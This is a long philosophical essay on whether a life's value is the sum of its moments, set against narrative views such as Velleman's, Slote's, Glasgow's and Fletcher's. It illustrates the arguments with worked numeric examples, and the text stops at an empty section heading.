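# The Narrative Shape of a Life and the Value of Arriving Rather Than Preparing

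## What is the difference between a good moment and a good life?

In philosophy, well-being is how well a person's life is going for that person. Philosophers often debate whether it consists in pleasure, getting what one wants, or things like friendship and knowledge. A narrower debate is about how the quality of a person's days relates to the quality of their life as a whole. This debate bears especially on people who spend their days preparing for something, because much of the value of their effort seems to lie outside those days.

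In the first century, the Roman philosopher Seneca mocked people who are always preparing to live. In *On the Shortness of Life*, he wrote of men who boast of their foresight and keep busy so that they can live better later that "they spend life in making ready to live!" He thought postponement was the greatest waste of life, because people give up each day as it comes in exchange for a promise about the future. Some men, he noted, plan to retire at fifty and give up their duties at sixty, though they have no guarantee of living that long. The emperor Augustus talked constantly about the leisure he would one day have, and even wrote to the senate about it, because he enjoyed the thought of leisure when he couldn't have it.

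Seneca objects to spending life preparing for the future because the future is in Fortune's hands, so the reward may never come, and because the present goes unused in the meantime. He doesn't object to preparation itself. In the same chapter he scolds people who live this way for reaching old age without having prepared for it, and earlier in the essay he says that learning how to live takes a whole lifetime. But suppose someone enjoys her days of preparation and uses them fully, and what she was preparing for never happens. It is less clear what Seneca could hold against her life, or whether anyone should hold anything against it.

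### Moments, lifetimes and the sum

Well-being is what is good for a particular person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry gives the example of a Vermeer painting, whose serenity is good but not good for the painting. Similarly, giving money to charity may be morally good without being good for the giver. A good life in this sense is one that went well for the person who lived it, whatever its merits as a moral example or a story.

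*Momentary well-being* is how well things are going for a person at a given time. *Lifetime well-being* is how good a person's life as a whole is for that person. David Velleman observes in *Well-Being and Time* (1991) that ordinary speech reflects this difference. People readily talk of someone having a good life, but when describing a single moment, they prefer to say that the person is doing well just then. In *The Passing of Temporal Well-Being*, Bramble adds a middle category for days, years and chapters of a life. He also quotes the philosopher Eden Lin, who warns against confusing momentary well-being with the total a person has accumulated so far. A typical eighty-year-old has accumulated more well-being than a typical infant but may be no better off today.

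Bramble himself accepts only lifetime well-being, the view that only whole lives go well or badly. Bradley (2021), in *A Defense of Temporal Well-Being*, replies that the disagreement is smaller than it looks. Bramble accepts that a stubbed toe hurts at particular times and that the pain makes the life worse, and Bradley thinks this is enough for us to keep talking about good and bad times. Most writers take good and bad times for granted and ask how they make up a good or bad life.

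The simplest answer is addition. Divide a life into T short stretches of equal length. Let w1 be the person's momentary well-being in the first stretch, w2 in the next, and so on to the end. Lifetime well-being, V, is then

V = w1 + w2 + ... + wT

*A new well-being atomism* (Hersch and Weltman 2022) defends a version of the *additive view*, in which a person's total well-being over any period is the sum of how well things went at each moment in it, and a whole life is just the longest such period. On a graph of momentary well-being against age, the total, V, is the area under the curve, and any stretch below zero counts against it.

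The position of that zero can change which of two lives has the higher total. The philosopher John Broome, who defends the sum, puts it at the level where going on living would make a person's life neither better nor worse, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Weighing Lives*. Suppose one person lives four decades at level 3 and another lives two decades at level 5. The longer life has the higher total, 12 to 10. If the zero was set too low and every level should be 2 points lower, the longer life is worth 4 and the shorter one 6. The ranking reverses because each decade loses 2 points and the longer life has more decades.

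Adding up well-being also assumes that it is a quantity that can be added. Lengths can be, because laying two rods end to end gives a rod whose length is the sum. In *The Sum of Well-Being*, Nebel looks for a similar operation for well-being, though he is mainly interested in adding it across people. Within one life, the obvious candidate is one stretch of living followed by another. He thinks every candidate, including this one, brings in controversial assumptions about what is good.

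### Why people start with the sum

Part of the sum's appeal is that it favours no time of life. A good year at eight counts exactly as much as an equally good year at eighty. Bramble quotes the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, who wrote that "Hereafter as such is to be regarded neither less nor more than Now." John Rawls, who was not a utilitarian, held much the same about the importance people should give to the different parts of their lives. Dorsey (2015) calls this principle temporal neutrality and distinguishes it from the principle that a whole life's welfare is an aggregate of momentary welfare. The plain sum satisfies both principles, but someone who added up the moments of a life and gave the last ones double weight would satisfy only the second.

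The sum also makes lives comparable. A short brilliant life and a long quiet one each come out as a single number, and so do the two lives a person might lead after taking one job or the other. It makes choices simpler too. For a woman of forty, with one stretch for each year, the formula splits in two:

V = (w1 + ... + w40) + (w41 + ... + wT)

If the value of a life is the sum of the value of its years, the total for the years a person has already lived is the same whatever she does next, and only the total for her remaining years can differ between her options. If she is wondering whether to carry on with something she began at twenty, she needs to know how the remaining years would go each way. The twenty years she has already spent on it matter to the comparison only where they affect what she can now do or enjoy. Some people will find this sensible and others cold.

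The main alternative is *holism*, the view that lifetime well-being depends on something besides the sum of momentary well-being. Holists disagree about what else matters. In *Atomism and Holism in the Theory of Personal Well-being*, Raibley surveys the candidates, which include the order of good and bad times and the connections among the events of a life. He uses "atomism" for the family of theories that includes the sum, and he points out that an average also ignores order. An extra mildly pleasant year always raises the sum but can lower the average.

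### What counts as going well

A theory of well-being has to explain what the w's measure. Philosophers usually sort these theories into three kinds. Hedonists hold that well-being is the balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theorists hold that people do well to the extent that they get what they want. Objective-list theorists hold that certain things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people, but not because people enjoy or want them.

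Any of these can go with addition or with holism, since a view about what is good for people leaves open how the goods of different times combine. Raibley notes that the best-known defenders of addition, Fred Feldman and Ben Bradley, are hedonists. But a hedonist could also be a holist, who thinks that pleasure is the only good thing and that a life in which pleasure grows is better than one in which it dwindles. An objective-list theorist could add up episodes of pleasure and episodes of knowledge, provided there is a common scale for them, which Raibley thinks is hard to find.

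Bradley calculates the value of a life from what he calls the basics, which are things good or bad for a person whose value doesn't come from the value of their parts. For a hedonist, these are single episodes of pleasure and pain. In the simplest version, the value of a Tuesday is the sum of the basics that occur that day, and the value of a life is the sum of all the basics in it. Adding Tuesday's value to the life's total would count the same pleasures twice.

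Desire theories fit the formula less smoothly. Suppose a girl of twelve longs to play in an orchestra and gets a seat at thirty, when she would rather be a lawyer. She never has the desire and the seat at the same time, so it is unclear when the seat benefits her, if it does at all. Anyone who adds up momentary well-being has to include the benefit in one of the w's or deny that she benefits. *Desire Satisfaction and Temporal Well-Being* is an attempt to settle when the benefit occurs.

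### Preparing and arriving

Something has *final value* if it is worth having for its own sake, and *instrumental value* if it is worth having as a means to something else. (Philosophers often write "intrinsic" for "final", though some distinguish the two.) The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) illustrates the difference by repeatedly asking what is good about a thing. Suppose a musician practises scales every morning for years. The scales are good because they make her fingers quick, and quick fingers are good because they let her play Brahms in an orchestra. Asked what is good about that, she might mention the pleasure, and one could ask about the pleasure too, but eventually she will have to answer that something is simply good. That thing has final value, and the scales get their instrumental value from it. The scales may also have some final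 value if she loves playing them.

*Preparing* is doing something because it makes a later good possible. *Arriving* is obtaining or doing what the preparation was for. A musician prepares during her years of practice and arrives when she plays in the orchestra. Arriving can last a long time, as when she holds that job for twenty years.

Adding the instrumental value of practicing scales to the final value of playing music is a mistake. Velleman, who rejects the additive view, argues that if means had value on top of that of their ends, people ought to reach their ends by the most roundabout route they could find, to collect more instrumental value. So on the additive view, preparation contributes to a life only through what it is like, or is worth in itself, while it is going on, and through what it later brings about.

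Suppose the musician has thirty years, and that without music she would have lived all of them at level 5.

| Life | Level in years 1–10 | Level in years 11–30 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never practises | 5 | 5 | 150 |
| Grim practice, joins the orchestra | 4 | 8 | 200 |
| Grim practice, never joins | 4 | 5 | 140 |
| Happy practice, never joins | 6 | 5 | 160 |

Grim practice lowers her total by one point a year for ten years, and a place in the orchestra raises it by 60. She can't be sure of getting in, though. If her chance is p, the expected total for grim practice is 140 + 60p, which beats the 150 of never practising as long as p is above one in six. Both of Seneca's reasons fit this arithmetic. The days people waste on getting ready give the early years low scores, and his warning about Fortune implies that p is smaller than planners like to think.

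How much arriving adds depends on the theory of well-being used to assign the numbers. For a hedonist, the 8 reflects how much she enjoys playing. A desire theorist would count her now having what she wanted, and an objective-list theorist might count the achievement. So an additive theorist can make arriving worth a great deal. On the plain version of the view, though, each w depends only on what is going on at the time, so having practised for the seat in the orchestra adds nothing to its value, and practice that leads to nothing is worth just as much. Some defenders of the sum, including Hersch and Weltman, have developed versions that relax this restriction.

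The woman who practised happily but never joined the orchestra has a total of 160, ten points more than if she had never picked up the instrument. Someone who holds the plain additive view would deduct nothing more for her never joining. Velleman would also consider whether her efforts were rewarded or wasted, because he thinks the value of a life depends partly on how its events relate to one another.

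## Why might a life be worth more or less than the sum of its moments?

Velleman's argument against the additive view in *Well-Being and Time* starts with two lives. One begins in deprivation and moves through a troubled youth and early setbacks to success in middle age and a peaceful retirement. The other begins with a blissful childhood and early triumphs, followed by a disastrous midlife and a miserable old age. Velleman gives no figures, but the comparison is easier to follow if we divide each life into four stretches of equal length and score each stretch for momentary well-being.

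| Life | Childhood | Early adulthood | Middle age | Old age | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 20 |
| Falling | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 20 |

Every stretch in the rising life has an equally good stretch in the falling one, so on the additive view neither life is better. Velleman expects most people to prefer the rising life because they think it went better for the person who lived it, not because it would make a better novel.

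He says his argument doesn't need the rising life to be better. In a footnote, he allows that a person might have reason to prefer great joys and sorrows to steady contentment, (9, 1, 9, 1) to (5, 5, 5, 5), or to prefer the contentment. He objects that the additive view rules out any such reason in advance, even though these preferences seem reasonable. This doesn't refute the additive view, because someone who holds it can grant that the preference for the rising life is natural and still think it a mistake.

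People who prefer the rising life might not be holding the numbers fixed. If they assume that joy and misery are more intense in old age, they are comparing something like (2, 4, 6, 9) with (8, 6, 4, 1), and the rising life already has the higher sum. Velleman doubts that people assume this. He thinks they would explain their preference by saying that it is better for a life to improve than to get worse, and wouldn't mention intensity. But he is guessing what they would say, and people's stated reasons are not always their real ones. Kauppinen (2014) reports in *The Narrative Calculus* that the hedonist Fred Feldman suspects they silently credit the rising life with the extra pleasure of watching things improve.

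Velleman also considers what adding up a life's moments implies about childhood, a point he borrows from the philosopher Connie Rosati. Suppose a life has four stretches, each scored from 0 to 10. A child who scores 8 in the first will end up with a total between 8 and 38, and a child who scores 2 will end up with between 2 and 32. A happy childhood would therefore permanently raise the least that the life could be worth, and an unhappy one would permanently lower the most. Velleman thinks nobody reads a biography this way. After the early chapters, readers know how the subject has fared so far, but they don't think, "He's already fifteen years to the good."

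This is less damaging to the sum than it sounds. The two ranges overlap from 8 to 32, so someone who accepts the sum can agree that a great deal is still open at fifteen. If there is no limit to how bad a later year can be, a happy childhood guarantees nothing. Rosati also pointed out to Velleman that people sometimes regret starting late on a career or a relationship, as if they had permanently lost something by the delay. Velleman replies that these people regret having been slow to take up the project that gave their life its plot, not how well off they were at twenty. That may be right about some of them, though a man who met his wife at fifty might simply wish for more years with her.

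### Late success and earned success

Michael Slote had already argued against the additive view in his book *Goods and Virtues* (1983) by comparing two politicians. One spends his early career out of power, reaches high office late, does a great deal of good, and dies in office at a decent old age. The other reaches the same office young and does as much good, but loses power and never regains it. Slote expects people to think the first politician more fortunate, and he takes this to show that goods count for more when they come late in life. He also gives more weight to the prime of life. Bramble quotes his remark that happy mature years can wipe the slate clean after an unhappy time at school.

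A weighted sum can express the preference for late goods. If the last stretch counts one and a half times as much as the others, the rising life scores 2 + 4 + 6 + 12 = 24 and the falling life scores 8 + 6 + 4 + 3 = 21.

Piper (1986), in *Review of Michael Slote's Goods and Virtues*, objected that a common preference for late success wouldn't show that the timing of success matters in itself. People may be picturing a late bloomer whose faith in himself consoled him through the early failures, and an early achiever full of self-doubt. The reaction can also change with the profession. Athletes expect to peak early, and a former champion may be quite content running a restaurant. A mathematician who fails when young may lose his confidence so completely that one freak success in old age does little for him.

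Velleman agrees with Slote about the politicians and with Piper that the date isn't what matters. He imagines a politician who knows nothing about his own life and must choose between ten years of success in his thirties and ten in his fifties. The politician can't know even his age, because a man in his forties might just want the good decade to be still ahead of him. Velleman suspects that the politician wouldn't care which he got, or might even prefer to succeed while young. He would care once he learned that the later success would come at the end of a slow climb and the earlier one before a collapse, because it matters to him whether he will find the goods, as Velleman puts it, "at the top of a chute or the top of a ladder."

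Kauppinen classes Velleman as a hybrid, who thinks that both the order of good and bad times and the story connecting them matter. That seems fair, except that for Velleman a trend matters because it changes what the events in it mean. Winning an election feels the same on the night whether it ends years of frustration or is the high point before a run of unforeseen failures, but it means something different in each case.

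### Same numbers, different stories

The meaning of events in a life depends on more than whether the life is getting better or worse. Suppose a politician toils without success for two periods of his life, with his well-being at level 3, and then lives two periods at level 8. In one version he wins an election, and in another he wins the lottery and retires young. Both lives improve by the same amount at the same age. But the election rewards his toil and shows that it was worthwhile, while he could have won the lottery without toiling at all. Velleman thinks that the two benefits can therefore contribute differently to the value of his life, even though they make him equally well off from day to day.

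Winning an election and winning a lottery are such different goods that it is hard to be sure one is imagining them as equal. Velleman's marriage example is a closer match. A person has ten troubled years of marriage, followed by many happy ones. In one version the couple divorce, the person remarries at once, and the first ten years look wasted. In the other the couple stay together, and the ten years look like the foundation of their happiness. Velleman supposes that the person is equally well off at each moment in both versions. He still thinks that someone in the happy second marriage could reasonably wish that the first had worked out, without believing that the first would have been any better to live in. Kauppinen adds the assumption that the person is right to regard the troubled years as a foundation. The example also requires that looking back on ten wasted years isn't painful,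 since the pain would make the person worse off in the later years.

A desire theorist can easily explain the marriage case. The person wanted the first marriage to succeed, and only one version fulfils that desire. So Velleman supposes that throughout the ten years the person also had an equally strong wish to start afresh with someone else, but never acted on it. Each ending now fulfils one old desire and frustrates the other, yet he still prefers the ending in which the couple's efforts pay off. He concludes that fulfilling a desire matters here because the person has struggled for it. The philosopher Peter Railton pointed out to him that he had left out the desire for a life in which one's efforts are rewarded. Velleman replies that his judgment about the life doesn't depend on the person having that desire. The argument then depends on whether the reader shares his judgment.

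Velleman's remaining example is the common belief that people should learn from their misfortunes. On the additive view, a lesson learned from a tragedy is worth only what it adds to later well-being, so a person could reasonably decline the lesson and read a good book instead. The tragedy doesn't gain value as a means to the lesson either, since Velleman holds that instrumental value isn't added to the value of the end. Yet people think it matters to learn from the tragedy in particular, even when it was a freak accident that involved no mistake the victim could avoid repeating. He explains that learning from a misfortune gives it a place in the person's progress through life, which redeems the loss, whereas reading a book might only offset it.

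Velleman denies that the election makes the years of toil better years, even if it changes what they mean. When a man dies in the middle of ambitious projects, nobody says that he had been faring worse and worse towards the end because he kept acquiring ambitions that death would frustrate. Nor do people say that a hard childhood wasn't so bad after all because the child's hopes came true thirty years later. The toil scored 3 when it happened and still scores 3 after the election, which changes only how much the toil contributes to the value of the life.

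Brown, in *Additive Value and the Shape of a Life*, sets the resulting argument out in numbered steps, adapting a version of Dorsey's. In brief:

1. The additive view is true only if the sum of momentary well-being can fully determine lifetime well-being.
2. Relations between events at different times help to determine lifetime well-being.
3. Those relations can't show up in a person's momentary well-being.
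4. So the additive view is false.

Velleman supports step 2 with his examples and step 3 mostly with observations about how people talk about the past. Dorsey (2015), in *The Significance of a Life's Shape*, accepts step 2 but rejects step 3, so he can still hold that a life is worth the sum of its moments.

### Why no formula will do

Velleman calls the value of a life a *strongly irreducible second-order good*. A second-order good is a valuable fact about other goods. Some second-order goods add no value beyond that of the goods they are about. If a woman gets a job that is good for her, it is also good that she got something good, but this second fact gives her no extra value. If it did, gaining that extra value would also be good and would give her still more, and so on without end.

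Other second-order goods do add something, and Velleman's example is a just distribution of benefits. Suppose two people have ten units of benefit between them. Someone who thinks that (5, 5) is better than (9, 1) thinks that a distribution can have value beyond the total. This extra value is only weakly irreducible, because anyone who knows the sizes of the shares can work it out. But if justice means giving people what they deserve, whether (9, 1) is just depends on what the two people have done. The value is then strongly irreducible, because nobody can work it out from the shares alone.

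Slote's weighted sum makes the value of a life irreducible only in the weak sense, since it needs nothing but the scores and their order. Velleman thinks that no such calculation can work, however elaborate, and the politician shows why. Any formula that takes scores in order must give one answer for (3, 3, 8, 8). If the election life and the lottery life differ in value, that answer is wrong for at least one of them. Extra weight for middle age wouldn't help, and neither would a bonus for improvement, because both lives would receive the same weight and the same bonus. (Velleman allows one exception. If someone spent a whole life semiconscious and inactive, there would be almost no story, and the sum would be right.)

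This step follows logically from the judgment that the two lives differ in value, and Velleman supports that judgment only with his examples. John Bigelow, John Campbell and Robert Pargetter, three philosophers who had also rejected the plain sum, wrote in 1990 that surely two people with the same well-being at every time, in lives of equal length, have had equally good lives. Velleman quotes them in a footnote and answers, "Surely not." It is hard to see what either side could say to persuade the other. They may disagree partly because they are measuring different things. Bigelow and his colleagues define momentary well-being as whatever it is whose pattern over time fixes the value of a life, so on their definition the election life could be better only if its momentary well-being were different.

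Rosati doubts that stories are responsible for the difference. In the National Humanities Center's *Narrative and Personal Good* (2010), she separates three claims: that relations among the parts of a life affect its value, that these relations are narrative, and that they contribute something no other theory of well-being already covers. She finds the first plausible and the third doubtful. She argues that if a pianist's success "means" that her years of study paid off, the pianist benefits from having achieved something worth achieving, and talk of meaning adds nothing. Even if Rosati is right, Velleman's conclusion about formulas could still hold, because a list of scores doesn't record who achieved what they set out to do.

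Velleman also concludes that some turns of plot may be so bad that no amount of momentary well-being before or after can make up for them. Under Slote's weights, enough extra well-being can always compensate. With the last stretch counting one and a half times, the falling life trails by 21 to 24, but if childhood rises from 8 to 10 and early adulthood from 6 to 8, it leads by 25 to 24. King (2018), in *Pulling Apart Well-Being at a Time and the Goodness of a Life*, likewise notes that Slote's time preference is compatible with the idea that extra well-being always improves a life at least a little, whenever it comes.

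Strong irreducibility doesn't lead to this further conclusion, however. If the value of a life were its sum plus 5 points for every long effort that succeeded, nobody could work it out from the scores alone, because they don't show which efforts succeeded. Enough pleasant years would still make up for any given number of wasted efforts. Velleman says only that some of these goods *may* not be exchangeable, and he recommends the idea because it fits people's reactions to lives that start happily and turn out badly.

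He also thinks it explains why there seems to be some wisdom in an old story about Solon, the Athenian lawgiver. As the Greek historian Herodotus tells it (I 29-32), Croesus, the very rich king of Lydia, showed Solon his treasuries and asked who was the happiest man he had ever seen. Solon named Tellus, an Athenian who saw his grandchildren grow up and died winning a battle. Croesus hoped at least for second place, but Solon gave it to Cleobis and Bito, two brothers who had yoked themselves to their mother's cart when the oxen were late and pulled it forty-five furlongs to a festival. Their mother prayed that they would receive the highest blessing open to mortals, and they fell asleep in the temple and never woke. As for the king, Solon said, "Call him, however, until he die, not happy but fortunate."

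Solon's refusal to judge Croesus isn't much evidence against the view that a life is worth the sum of its moments. He says that a life of seventy years has 26,250 days and any of them may bring ruin, but someone adding up the moments would also have to wait until the end to know the total. His praise of the brothers Cleobis and Biton is harder to square with addition, because they died young and missed decades that might have been good. But Solon also takes their story to show that death is better for people than life, and if most years are worse than nothing, dying young raises the total.

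### Why good moments might not add up

After arguing "on rather intuitive grounds", Velleman turns to theory in the second half of his essay and tries to explain how good moments could fail to add up. He observes that two egg rolls are usually worth less than twice as much as one, while an egg roll with plum sauce is worth more than the egg roll and the sauce would be separately. It might seem that well-being can't behave like this, because any effect of one egg roll on the value of the next is already included in how well off the person is, so five units of well-being would count the same whatever came before them.

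Velleman thinks that adding up the value of a life's moments treats well-being as a substance that could be distilled from the facts. In his view, how well off someone is depends on how her state compares with the other states she might be in, and any assessment of it leaves some facts out. An assessment of her finances leaves out her health, although a million dollars may do more for a healthy woman than for a dying one. So nobody can find out how well off she is overall by adding her financial, physical and emotional well-being, even with a common unit for all three. Similarly, someone with red hair and a hot temper isn't doubly unusual if the two tend to go together. He argues that an assessment of momentary well-being is also partial, because it ignores how the facts of that moment interact with what came before and what will follow.

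The comparison with probability shows only that the scores for a life's moments need not add up to the value of the life. If hair colour and temper were independent, multiplying their probabilities would give the right probability for the combination. Similarly, if the value of what happens at one time never depended on what happened at another, adding the scores would give the right value for a life. The election and marriage examples were supposed to establish that it does depend on this. Velleman's theory makes the examples easier to believe by explaining how they could be true, but it gives no separate reason to think that they are. It more clearly weakens the idea that amounts of good must add up simply because they are amounts.

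One could also hold the opposite view, that only the judgment about a whole life is real, and a judgment about a moment is a partial view of it, to be ignored wherever the two conflict. A person's well-being on a Tuesday would then be Tuesday's share of the value of her life, and the shares would add up to the whole. Velleman replies that people can choose whether to look at their lives from a financial point of view, but they can't choose whether to live one moment at a time. They also think about their lives as wholes, and he holds that both points of view are part of being a person, so what is good from either is really good for that person. On his account, everyone has an interest both in being well off now and in having a good life, and neither interest automatically overrides the other.

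Velleman accepts the strange conclusion that no sequence of moments can be better for a cow than any other, although a cow can be well or badly off at a given moment. He holds that nothing can be good in itself for a creature that can't care about it, and he assumes that a cow can't think of itself as lasting through time. He thinks this conclusion explains why death can harm a person but not a cow. It also seems to imply that two weeks of pain are no worse for a cow than one. Most farmers and vets would think that halving a cow's illness does it some good, which is a reason to doubt either his principle or his assumption about cows.

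### Prudence and the end of a life

Philosophers have traditionally described prudence as giving equal weight to momentary goods whenever they occur, and imprudence as preferring the nearer ones. Velleman suggests that imprudence may instead be caring too much about momentary goods. On his view, someone who balances present pleasures against future ones can still be imprudent if she never considers what kind of life they make up, and someone who chooses a smaller good now over a larger one later can be prudent if her life is better for it.

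Velleman's view changes what a woman of forty should consider when deciding whether to continue something she began at twenty. Suppose her remaining years would total 100 points of well-being if she continued and succeeded, and 110 if she did something else. On the additive view, the past twenty years count the same either way, so she should change course. On Velleman's view, how much those years contribute to the value of her life still partly depends on what she does next. Success would make them a good investment, and giving up might make them a waste, so continuing could be better for her even though her remaining years would total ten points less. Velleman thinks this is also why people worry so much about middle age. Almost any childhood can be the start of a good life, but by forty a person's life has a particular story, and there may be only a few good ways to continue it.

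It is unclear how much weight she should give this. As Kauppinen points out, Velleman offers examples but no systematic theory of what makes a life story good for the person living it. His essay doesn't indicate whether redeeming twenty years is worth ten points or fifty, or whether points are the right measure. A person could also misuse the idea to justify staying in a hopeless career, though it favours carrying on only if the effort is likely to pay off. Stopping needn't make the years a waste. In a footnote to the marriage example, Velleman says a failed first marriage is no longer a dead loss if it teaches the person how to make the second one work.

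Velleman also applies his view to decisions about medical treatment at the end of life, which he compares to ending a story. A patient may rationally accept death with some good weeks still to come, or want to live on through hardship, depending on which would make the better ending. Many people think instead that a patient's reason to go on living depends on whether the remaining days would be good or bad. Velleman later qualified his view considerably. In the introduction to *Beyond Price* (2015), a collection that reprints the essay, he argues that love for a person, rather than self-interest, should guide such choices. If the person can still make the choice rationally, he argues, love gives a reason against choosing death, at least for the time being. He adds that his attitude to death has gradually changed and that he no longer thinks there is one right way to feel about it.

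In 1991, Velleman defended each point of view by insisting that someone really occupies it. Another essay in the collection, *So It Goes*, raises a more basic problem for that argument. In it, he considers the possibility that the enduring self, which is supposed to last from childhood to old age, is an illusion produced by the way experience and memory work. If it is, it becomes unclear who occupies the point of view from which a whole life is good or bad. Velleman says that his brief doubts fall far short of proving that the idea of such a self makes no sense.

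## Which feature of a life's shape is supposed to matter?

Philosophers who think a life can be worth more or less than the sum of its moments disagree about why. Most start from the preference for a life that improves, and have proposed several rules that would justify it. The rules are easiest to compare on a rising life, (2, 4, 6, 8), and a falling life, (8, 6, 4, 2), which both add up to 20. Velleman's politician is a harder test, because his life scores (3, 3, 8, 8) whether he wins the election or the lottery.

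### Later years

One rule gives more weight to later times. If the four stretches of a life count 0.7, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.3 times, the two lives come out like this:

Rising: (0.7 × 2) + (0.9 × 4) + (1.1 × 6) + (1.3 × 8) = 22

Falling: (0.7 × 8) + (0.9 × 6) + (1.1 × 4) + (1.3 × 2) = 18

The weights average one, so a life spent at a steady 5 still scores 20. But a point of well-being in old age is worth nearly twice as much as a point in childhood, without any justification for the difference. Someone who picks these weights because they produce the right ranking has only restated the preference for the rising life.

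Slote gave extra weight to the prime of life, which, according to Fletcher in *All's Well That Ends Well?*, is the stage of full biological development. But weights that peak in the middle don't always favour improvement. With weights of 0.5, 1.5, 1.5 and 0.5, the rising and falling lives tie at 20. The rising life scores higher only if the prime comes late enough to include more of its good years. Kauppinen adds that people prefer an improving year to a worsening one, and weights for whole stages of life can't account for that.

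### The end

Fletcher himself defends a rule he calls End of Life: how well off people are at the end of their lives contributes more to lifetime well-being than how well off they are at any other point. He thinks the end may be as short as someone's last hours. The end comes when consciousness stops for good, even if the body lives on.

Fletcher supports the rule with choices about pain. Suppose you had to decide when you or someone you love would suffer agony, and you would immediately forget having chosen. He thinks you would avoid the very end of life, even though pain then has no after-effects, but wouldn't care whether it came at thirty-one or thirty-two. If two strangers were in equal agony and you had one dose of painkiller, he thinks learning that one of them was dying would give you a reason to treat that one. He would also choose a vet whose vaccinations hurt but whose euthanasia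 is painless over one whose vaccinations are painless but whose euthanasia hurts, assuming the dog forgets the vaccination at once.

These cases make it plausible that the end matters somewhat more than other times, but it would have to matter much more to support the preference for the rising life. Fletcher doesn't say how much weight the last hours should have. Suppose a life lasts eighty years, so that each stretch is twenty years long, and the last day counts for as much as five ordinary years at the same level. The rising life then gains about 2 points, a quarter of its final 8, and the falling life gains half a point. They score 22 and 20.5, so the rule ranks them correctly. But a last day of agony would then harm a life as much as five years of agony in middle age. If the last day counts for only a month, the harm is easier to believe, but the rising life's lead shrinks to 0.025 points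 on a total of 20.

A heavy weight on the ending also makes it better for some people to die sooner. Fletcher accepts this, saying he would rather die fully aware than linger unresponsive for a few more days with only basic sensory pleasure. He compares such a life to a television series that runs too long. That seems reasonable for a few days. But if the last day counts as much as five years, someone who fell from level 8 to level 1 would need another thirty-five years at level 1 to make up for the weaker ending, and many people would accept a much shorter extension.

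### Gains and losses

The philosopher Joshua Glasgow argued in 2013 that improvement is good in itself and decline is bad in itself. In a passage that Fletcher quotes, he says that losing is "no fun at all". If losing is unpleasant, of course, the scores already include the unpleasantness. Glasgow means that the change does further harm. In the simplest version of his view, each change in level adds to or subtracts from the total, and g is how much a change of one point is worth:

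V = w1 + w2 + w3 + w4 + g × [(w2 − w1) + (w3 − w2) + (w4 − w3)]

The levels in between cancel, so the bracket equals w4 − w1, the difference between where the person finished and where she started. If g is a half, the rising life scores 20 + 3 = 23 and the falling life 20 − 3 = 17. Anyone who multiplied the first stretch by 0.5 and the last by 1.5, and left the middle ones alone, would get the same answers for every life. So this version of the view ranks lives exactly as a weighted sum would, although it has a better explanation for the weights. (Fletcher notes that Glasgow's full view may be more complex.)

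The formula also shows the view's main difficulty. A lower w1 means a bigger improvement, so the view seems to give us some reason to want a bad start. Fletcher imagines a rich man who has lost all memory of the first half of his life and hires someone to research it. The researcher reports, as good news, that his early years were horrible, which means his life has gone uphill. Fletcher also imagines expectant parents who leave Nice Town for Underwhelming Town so that their child will have a slightly worse childhood and therefore a life that improves. He thinks the man has no reason at all to be pleased and the parents have no reason to move.

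Glasgow replies to cases like these by suggesting that the value of a slope is always smaller than the difference in level between its two ends, so g in the formula is less than one. Raising the first stretch by a point then adds one to the sum and subtracts less than one because the improvement is smaller, so a worse childhood never makes a life better overall. Fletcher calls this coherent but ad hoc. He says it would give the shape of a life so little value that even the slightest loss of well-being would outweigh it.

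Whether that is fair depends on how long the stretches are. With four stretches of twenty years, g can be a half, and the rising life beats the falling one by six points, which isn't slight. But nothing in the view requires stretches of twenty years. If each stretch is a day, an eighty-year life has 29,220 of them, and the rising and falling lives each add up to 146,100. g must still be less than one, or parents could improve a child's life by making its first day miserable. The rising life's bonus is then less than 6, so Fletcher is right that the slope could do little more than break ties. A defender of Glasgow's view would have to explain why improvements should be measured over decades, or find a better formula.

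It is also unclear when an improvement benefits someone. In *When the Shape of a Life Matters*, Campbell (2015) distinguishes two meanings of "the shape of a life". He argues that one kind of shape can be good or bad for people at particular moments, but the other can't be good or bad for them at all. So he sees no need for benefits that occur at no particular time.

Glasgow's best case for his view is a comparison of two years, which Kauppinen quotes. In one, you start out lonely and unemployed and end up in love and happily employed. In the other, you start with love and fulfilling work and end with neither. All the changes are due to luck, and the achievements and failures are the same in both years. Most people would still choose the improving year. Kauppinen would too, but he suspects that people who choose it assume the person was looking for love and work all along, which makes one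 year a story of success and the other a story of failure.

A harder case for Kauppinen comes from the philosopher Elizabeth Harman. One gay man lives through a change from exclusion to acceptance, and another lives through the reverse. Neither did anything to bring the change about, yet the first life seems better. Kauppinen replies that people who identify with a group may share in its successes and failures. He calls this reply speculative, and it is hard to see how it would help with a man who didn't identify with any group but was treated better over time.

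### What the scores leave out

The table shows how the rules treat all four lives.

| Rule | Rising | Falling | Election | Lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 20 | 20 | 22 | 22 |
| Later years weigh more | 22 | 18 | 24 | 24 |
| Last day counts as five years | 22 | 20.5 | 24 | 24 |
| Gains good, losses bad (g = ½) | 23 | 17 | 24.5 | 24.5 |

Every rule in the table except the plain sum favours the rising life. As Velleman's argument about formulas implies, none of them distinguishes the election from the lottery.

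Dorsey goes further than Velleman and doubts that the timing of well-being matters at all. In passages that Fletcher quotes, he imagines two people who spend their whole lives attached to a machine that stimulates pleasure. One person's pleasure starts at zero and rises twice a year, while the other's starts high and falls at the same rate. Dorsey finds it implausible that one of them has the better life. He also argues that if a life of rising well-being is better than one of falling well-being, the same should be true of a weekend, and he doesn't think it is.

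Fletcher answers that a novel's ending matters more than the ending of one of its chapters, so what is true of whole lives needn't be true of weekends. Dorsey anticipated this and asked about a creature whose whole life lasted from Friday to Sunday. Fletcher accepts that such a life would be better if it improved over time. He says much the same about children who die very early from illness, whose lives are too short for the rewards of long effort. He says the pleasure machine case is misleading because neither person in it ever suffers. He thinks most people would see a difference if one life began in pain and the other ended in it. That may be so, but it better supports a special concern about dying in pain than a general rule about the timing of well-being.

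### Efforts that bear fruit

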